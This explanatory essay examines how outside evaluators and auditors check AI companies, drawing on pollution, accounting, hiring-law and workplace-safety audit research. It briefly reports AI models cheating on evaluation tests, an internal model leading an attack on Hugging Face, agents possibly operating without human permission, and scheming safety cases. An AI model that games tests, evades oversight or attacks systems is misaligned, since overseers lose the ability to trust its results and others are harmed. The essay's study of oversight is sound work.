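Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work and repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less independent evidence than the other three assessments.

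### What the company could keep out of the report

The companies have good reasons to want some control over publication. An evaluator who works inside a developer may see how it trains its models, which would be valuable to competitors. Attackers might also learn from a report how to get around a safeguard. A company that cannot keep anything confidential will show evaluators less. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details.

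Confidential details are often also evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a particular training method taught a model to hide its mistakes. The method may be a trade secret, but readers cannot assess the danger without some description of it.

OpenAI's contract excerpts from November 2025 required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing research. Results from unreleased models were confidential, and so were the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts.

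METR worked under similar conditions when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says it understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

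OpenAI nevertheless approved some unflattering findings. METR had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The cheating also made it very hard to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures, so readers could see how much the estimate depended on its judgement. Investors in CDOs would have benefited if rating agencies had likewise published the rating model's result beside their adjustment.

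A published critical report is some evidence that the company uses its veto narrowly. The evidence is limited because outsiders do not see the reports that a company blocks or that an evaluator decides not to write.

METR's report in May covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of its information.

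Letting companies withdraw silently can produce the same bias as rating shopping. Suppose eight companies begin an assessment and four have a serious weakness. If three of those four withdraw after reading their private results, the public report will cover five companies, only one of which has the weakness. Readers will see a rate of 20% instead of 50%. There is no sign that anyone withdrew from METR's exercise, but its report would have looked much the same if a fifth company had. Readers also can't treat a company's absence as a bad sign, since most absent companies may never have taken part. Requiring evaluators to name every company that starts would solve both problems, although fewer companies might agree to start.

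Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Other ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

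*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it can check and approve reports by new evaluators until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

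The November agreements partly bear this out. The table compares them with METR's two earlier assessments.

| Assessment | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Any conclusion that depends on non-public information | That OpenAI reviewed the post and held this right |
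| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential evidence, and employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

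The restriction on Transluce may matter more. OpenAI never released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so Transluce could not publish its results if it found similar behaviour in another internal model. It would give the full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but a buyer reading the public version would not see them.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have endorsed stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, AI companies would not own their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment would not depend on findings. Evaluators would have full editorial control, the same level of access as highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation, including the loss of funding. Companies could request redactions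 only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Transluce's published terms meet several of these conditions but fall short on access and on results from internal models. Many signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from the conditions, which is a reason to examine their arguments.

### Auditors by 31 December

Outsiders will soon learn very little about a large AI company from the fact that it has hired an outside auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no deadlines at first, but the White House published some in December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors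 to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish. The pledges are also voluntary, although the administration has been considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm for a narrow review that no outsider ever reads, or by hiring a demanding evaluator and publishing everything. If all six have an auditor by January, anyone judging them will have to compare the contracts.

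Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has described its four pilots as carrying out its commitments under the accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. The pilots may be a sensible first step, and OpenAI voluntarily published a lot about them. But a buyer who reads only that OpenAI "has external auditors" wouldn't learn that the evaluators' access differed from what Altman had promised.

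The retailer's vendor may soon advertise that its refund agent runs on an "independently audited" model. That audit would cover the developer's model or practices, but probably not the vendor's payment tools and settings. The retailer has more influence over an assessment of the agent itself. It could ask the vendor to pay for the assessment but choose the evaluator itself, agree the scope before testing starts, and have the evaluator send its report to both companies at the same time. The vendor could still request redactions to protect its secrets, as long as the evaluator was free to say whether they changed the conclusion. The contract should also require the evaluator to tell the retailer if the vendor ends the work early.

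## What makes an audit find faults

If the retailer does choose the evaluator itself, it needs to know what a good one looks like. The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo gave the standard definition of audit quality in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). It is the probability that an auditor both finds a fault and reports it:

audit quality = chance of finding a fault × chance of reporting it once found

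Suppose a highly skilled firm would find 90% of the serious faults in the refund agent but report only 40% of those it found, because it hopes for more work from the vendor. Its audit quality is 36%. A mediocre firm with no ties to the vendor might find 50% of the faults and report 90% of those, which gives an audit quality of 45%, so the retailer should hire the mediocre firm. Even if the skilled firm found every fault, its audit quality would rise only to 40%.

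The definition also shows how much a clean report is worth. If an auditor never invents faults, a sound product always gets a clean report, and a faulty one gets a clean report whenever the audit fails. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is therefore

1 ÷ (1 − audit quality)

This ratio is about 1.6 for the skilled firm and about 1.8 for the mediocre one. A retailer who started at even odds and received a report of no serious faults would be 61% confident that the agent had none if the report came from the skilled firm, and 65% if it came from the mediocre one. Neither report should reassure the retailer much. An auditor who found 90% of faults and reported 90% of those would have a quality of 81% and a ratio of 5.3, and the retailer would be 84% confident. A report that describes a serious fault is convincing from any of the three auditors.

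The two probabilities also affect each other. An auditor who doesn't intend to report a fault has little reason to spend money looking for one.

### The Gujarat experiment

This seems to have happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

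*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

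Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under the new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
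3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These second measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

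Back-checking one reading in five is enough to worry an auditor who often invents readings. An auditor who invented one reading would have an 80% chance of escaping detection, but one who invented ten would have only an 11% chance of escaping on all of them (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table covers all the pollutants together, and its figures for the new system are approximate because they combine several statistical estimates.

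| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Largest share of violations that auditors can have reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row gives an upper limit on audit quality in DeAngelo's sense. Under the old system, auditors reported at most about a third of the violations. For airborne particles they did far worse, since 59% of the back-checks exceeded the limit but only 7% of the auditors' readings did.

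Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were just within the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings taken a week or two apart will sometimes fall on different sides of the limit, but that doesn't explain this clustering. Someone who saw only the auditors' reports could have noticed it, but it might also have come from plants aiming to comply as cheaply as possible, an explanation that the back-checks ruled out.

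Differences in skill don't explain the results either. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, with the same people and equipment. Their reports were about 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, where different incentives led them to report more honestly.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and most came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

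The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

Plants also had reason to believe the regulator would act on audit reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on an AI company may change less, since outsiders have seldom seen these companies respond to bad findings.

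### Why the experiment can't show which change worked

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not which parts were responsible. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and also accept a second payment from the plant.

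The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. That suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the jump. Auditors under the old system also seem to have reported more accurately after one of their plants had a back-check.

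Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would adopt one of the four changes. If companies still chose their evaluators and nobody repeated the tests, the Gujarat results would give little reason to expect an improvement. The readings in Gujarat were also easy to check, because a second laboratory could sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a broadly similar number. To check an AI evaluation, a second team would need the same version of the model, the same settings and a repeatable test.

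### Company accounts and factory inspections

Companies listed on American stock markets still choose and pay their own auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 they have had to report on their internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. If a control is so weak that a serious error in the accounts could get through, the company has to disclose the weakness.

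In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) tested these disclosures by studying companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. The weaknesses must have existed when the companies published the original accounts, so the companies should have disclosed them in their original control reports. Only about a third did. Companies were less likely to have disclosed a weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. They were more likely to have disclosed one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or the managers had recently changed.

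Clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to have disclosed their weaknesses. This seems to conflict with DeAngelo's argument that large firms should be more honest because they have more clients to lose if their dishonesty is exposed. But Rice and Weber's sample contains only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. If a large firm found a weakness early and made the client fix it, the client might never have appeared in the sample. Because the sample is limited in this way, the one-third figure also doesn't apply to company audits in general.

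The United States also has a body that checks the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In its 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had signed an opinion without gathering enough evidence for it. The rate was 46% the year before, and 20% in 2024 for the four largest firms. The accounts themselves may still have been correct. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Its inspectors mainly review the auditor's files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat went back to the plant and measured the pollution again.

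Research on factory audits gives some idea of which auditors find more faults. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, and when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

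These are correlations, and nobody measured the true conditions a second time. A brand might send its best-trained auditors to the factories it already suspects, and those auditors would then find more faults partly because the factories have more. Still, the retailer can act on most of these findings easily. It can pay for the assessment itself, ask who will be on the team and what they have tested before, and request some new people each year. Replacing only part of the team would make sense, because new people take longer to learn how the agent works.

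### Four levels of assurance for AI

A buyer who hears that an AI company has passed an audit needs to know how closely the auditor was able to look. Brundage and colleagues propose describing this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What a favourable report would support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
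| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of the system and a few company records | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to bring out; staff who don't follow the written policy; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internal information about the models, company records and staff interviews | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas that nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
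| AAL-3 | Years; full access to the models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | The company has no major undisclosed training run or safety gap | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access; checks on the computer hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The claim holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Ways of cheating that the designers of the checks have never thought of |

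The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which could be that the safeguards are poor. A buyer should therefore ask for the conclusion as well as the level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if companies and others soon began investing heavily.

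OpenAI's November pilots appear to fall around the two lower levels. Transluce's six-week pilot is close to the length of an AAL-1 audit, although Transluce will see more internal material than that level requires. Apollo Research's four-month pilot is long enough for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor would interview staff from several departments, and OpenAI's limits on Apollo's conversations could make that difficult. Neither pilot would entitle OpenAI to claim that an outsider had ruled out concealment.

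Deeper access mainly raises an auditor's chance of finding a fault. To make the auditor more likely to report it, Brundage and colleagues add independence rules that get stricter at each level. An AAL-2 auditor should not depend on one client for its income, and staff should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. They also say an auditor should count a refusal of access against the company unless the company has a good reason, as existing standards for financial auditors provide. If the auditor only left the subject out of the report, the company would have a reason to refuse.

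### What exactly the auditor examined

An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The auditor may test the best-known product while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that behaves well in conversation is allowed to run long chains of actions. Or a company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model with no safeguards.

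The refund agent could easily change in this way. A month after the audit, the vendor might raise the agent's $50 cap to $500, and the report would then be accurate only for the version the evaluator saw.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues met this problem when they reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind. In it, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals the company did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, working mainly from what DeepMind had published. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

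The reviewers could not tell what system the argument covered. "AI model" might have meant only the language model, or also its tools, its long-term memory and the filters around it. A model that can't do much harm in a test window may be able to do more with a memory and access to company software. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but it didn't specify which teams would use the model or who would supervise them. That could mean a group of AI researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Gmail and Android. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the document when it decided to deploy the model.

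The reviewers also didn't have the supporting engineering documents, such as an analysis of what could go wrong, if DeepMind had produced any. They spent much of their time reconstructing this material. They say that with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for what was missing.

Barrett and colleagues accept that a company may have to keep some evidence confidential. They recommend that the company then say the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing a clear argument, since a vaguer one would have given the reviewers less to criticise. The retailer can avoid the same confusion by having the evaluator state on the first page which version it tested, with which tools, caps and filters.

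### Why access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to turn AI companies' promises of deeper access into useful results. Gujarat's old audit system shows that access doesn't guarantee them. Auditors could enter the plants with their instruments three times a year, but the regulator learned very little from their audits.

Those auditors had a legal limit and an agreed way to measure against it, but AI evaluators often have neither. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports giving outsiders a role but worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.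 A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

Evaluators can also get access too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument fits what OpenAI disclosed, since an evaluator who tested only public releases would never have seen the model mainly responsible.

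An evaluator who is inside the company at the right time can collect evidence, but also needs a claim that the evidence could show to be false. "The agent is secure" is too vague to test. The retailer could instead ask the vendor to claim that a named version, with the $50 cap in place, will pay fewer than 2 in every 1,000 fraudulent requests of an agreed kind. By the rule of three, an evaluator who sent 1,500 such requests and got no payments could be 95% confident that the claim was true. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If the first evaluator had skipped the work or softened the results, their results would probably disagree.

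### New York's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that scores or ranks people who apply for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use such a tool until it has been audited and the employer has given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor must compare results by race and sex every year, and the employer must post the audit publicly. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

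*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, checked 391 employers for these documents about five months later and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, so the share of websites with posted audits, 5%, looks low.

The students could not conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. Two companies could use identical software but give its scores different weight, so that only one of them needed an audit. If the students found no audit, the employer might also not use such software, might not have heard of the law, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not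 those that don't.

Auditors calculate the share of each group that the software selects and divide it by the share for the most-selected group. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all of the audits that employers posted reported ratios above 0.8, although the city's law sets no minimum.

Employers' discretion may explain this. Suppose 100 employers have audits done, and 60 get good ratios and 40 get bad ones. If half of the employers with good results post them, but only two of those with bad results do, then 94% of the posted audits will look good. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to post it. Breaking the city's law could cost at most about $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case worth much more.

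The audits may also have been shallow. Most employers get their software from a vendor, and neither they nor the auditors they hire normally have access to its inner workings or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and examine very different things.

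New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, later checked how well the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found very little wrong. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has fully investigated these violations, but the gap between the two reviews is large enough to cast doubt on the city's findings.

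The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 information line about hiring software. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The small number of complaints was therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying.

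The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had to depend on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review bias audits more thoroughly and to check that employers repeat them each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that the city declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

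## Telling controls that work from controls kept for show

Control theater means controls that a company displays and documents but that do little to prevent or catch harm. For example, an employer could obey New York City's audit law by posting a bias audit every year without changing how it selects people. Control theater doesn't require bad intentions, because people often run a useless control believing that it works.

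Suppose the retailer wants the refund agent to handle larger sums, and the vendor promises that every refund above $50 will need approval from one of its staff. If the approver says yes to everything, the control operates and puts a person's name on every large refund, but it doesn't stop any bad ones.

### How a control turns into theater

A vendor may intend a control to be for show from the start. If it gives one approver 5,000 requests in an eight-hour shift, that person has less than six seconds for each, and the control mainly helps salespeople, who can say the system has human oversight.

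Often nobody plans for a control to be only for show. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following the rules closely would get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the rules but don't follow them closely. The vendor might introduce approvals because every large customer asks about them, but if it then judges its approvers by how quickly shoppers get their money, they will soon learn to approve requests without reading them.

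An audit may not reveal whether a control works. In a 1997 book, the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors had come to examine organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself. Such an auditor would check that the vendor has an approval policy, trains its approvers and records every decision. The vendor could pass without anyone checking whether any approved refund was correct, and the audit would mainly encourage it to keep better records.

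A sincere and careful approver can fail too. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, with examples from past accidents and everyday safety work. Suppose the approver studies every case summary closely, but the agent writes the summaries. If a fraudster has convinced the agent that a parcel never arrived, the summary will contain the false claim. The approver would accept this refund as readily as an honest one, so the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, even though the careful review makes everyone feel safer.

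The hurried approver needs more colleagues, while the careful one needs to see the customer's own messages and the courier's delivery records. Someone judging a control also can't rely on whether the people who run it seem honest, since the careful approver would seem honest even without those records.

### Companies that promised and companies that didn't

The effects of adopting a safety programme without sanctions have been measured in the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% a decade earlier. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched the programme, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

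According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, none of which set a limit on pollution. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could meet that requirement by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

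King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had reported to the government. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they worked out how much a plant would normally emit given its size and products:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

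Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members, so membership alone was weak evidence that a company was dirty. Members didn't clean up faster either. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among other companies and by only about 2 among members. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts while improving more slowly than competitors that hadn't joined.

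The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker. In one analysis, members fell behind by more than chance would explain, but in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap could have been due to chance. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

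Membership in an industry self-regulation program may have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used the regulatory pressure that companies faced over pollution. The estimate would be too high if that pressure also made plants take more care over accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large.

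Both estimates still favour the programme. They needn't contradict King and Lenox. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its emissions mostly affect the neighbours, so members had more reason of their own to carry out the rules on accidents than the rules on emissions.

The industry later added outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and a security programme that required third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found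 none on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but the six AI companies that have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors will need to show more than the fact that they hired them.

Research on ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, helps explain how certification can achieve so little. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities did not, on the whole, perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better. The rest did no better than uncertified ones, and Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that they had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems. The standard seems to have helped companies that followed it, but a buyer who saw only the certificate couldn't tell which companies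 those were.

### Inspections that companies could not arrange

Government inspectors have a better record. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries by 26%. The margins of error are wide (2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs), but neither includes zero. The researchers found no evidence of lost jobs or sales.

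Random selection matters here because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident. Injury rates tend to fall back after a sudden rise whether or not anyone inspects, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections.

Levine (2012) testified to Congress that recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if fewer people get hurt, because inspectors often find that an employer's injury log is incomplete and order it to keep a better one. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Levine and colleagues therefore used workers' compensation claims, because inspections don't change anyone's incentive to record those.

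Levine also warned Congress about badges for good performance. The federal safety agency, OSHA, runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below the average for their industries. But a company needs a below-average rate to join and to stay. If 100 companies with average rates adopted the programme's methods, and the methods were useless, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by chance. Only those companies could join, so every member would seem to have improved. A badge reserved for AI vendors with few incidents would appear to work for the same reason.

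A much larger federal lottery, covering 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010, gave a less certain result than California's. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About a quarter of the workplaces not chosen were inspected within three years anyway, so the comparison would understate any benefit of inspection.

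Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better targeting its inspections. Inspections probably work, but each one removes only a small part of the danger.

### Signs that nobody staged

Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot without visiting. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what they could measure over the internet. Some of their 258 measurements concerned poor upkeep, such as mail servers that would relay anyone's messages or website certificates that browsers didn't trust. Others recorded spam, phishing and network scanning from the organisation's own addresses.

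The measurements of poor upkeep date from the first half of 2013, and a forecasting model was trained and tested on reports of more than 1,000 incidents from the following months. At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that did not. Organisations without an incident were therefore nine times as likely to go unflagged as those with one (90% against 10%). This gives the absence of a flag a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety, which makes it much stronger evidence than publishing a safety framework, with its illustrative ratio of 1.13.

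A flagged organisation may still be unlikely to have an incident. If 1% of all organisations were going to have one, only about 8% of the flagged ones would. Liu and colleagues believe that organisations vastly under-report incidents, so some of those counted as safe probably had breaches too. When a victim's website was on a hosting company's network, the researchers sometimes had to treat the host's entire network as the victim.

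The faults they measured didn't necessarily give an attacker a way in. But an untrusted certificate is a sign that nobody routinely checks certificates, and an organisation without that routine may lack others. Such signs are useful because they come from everyday work, not from an effort to impress outsiders. Compensation claims are similar, since injured workers file them to get paid. If insurers began setting premiums by these signs, companies would fix the visible faults first, as Goodhart's law predicts.

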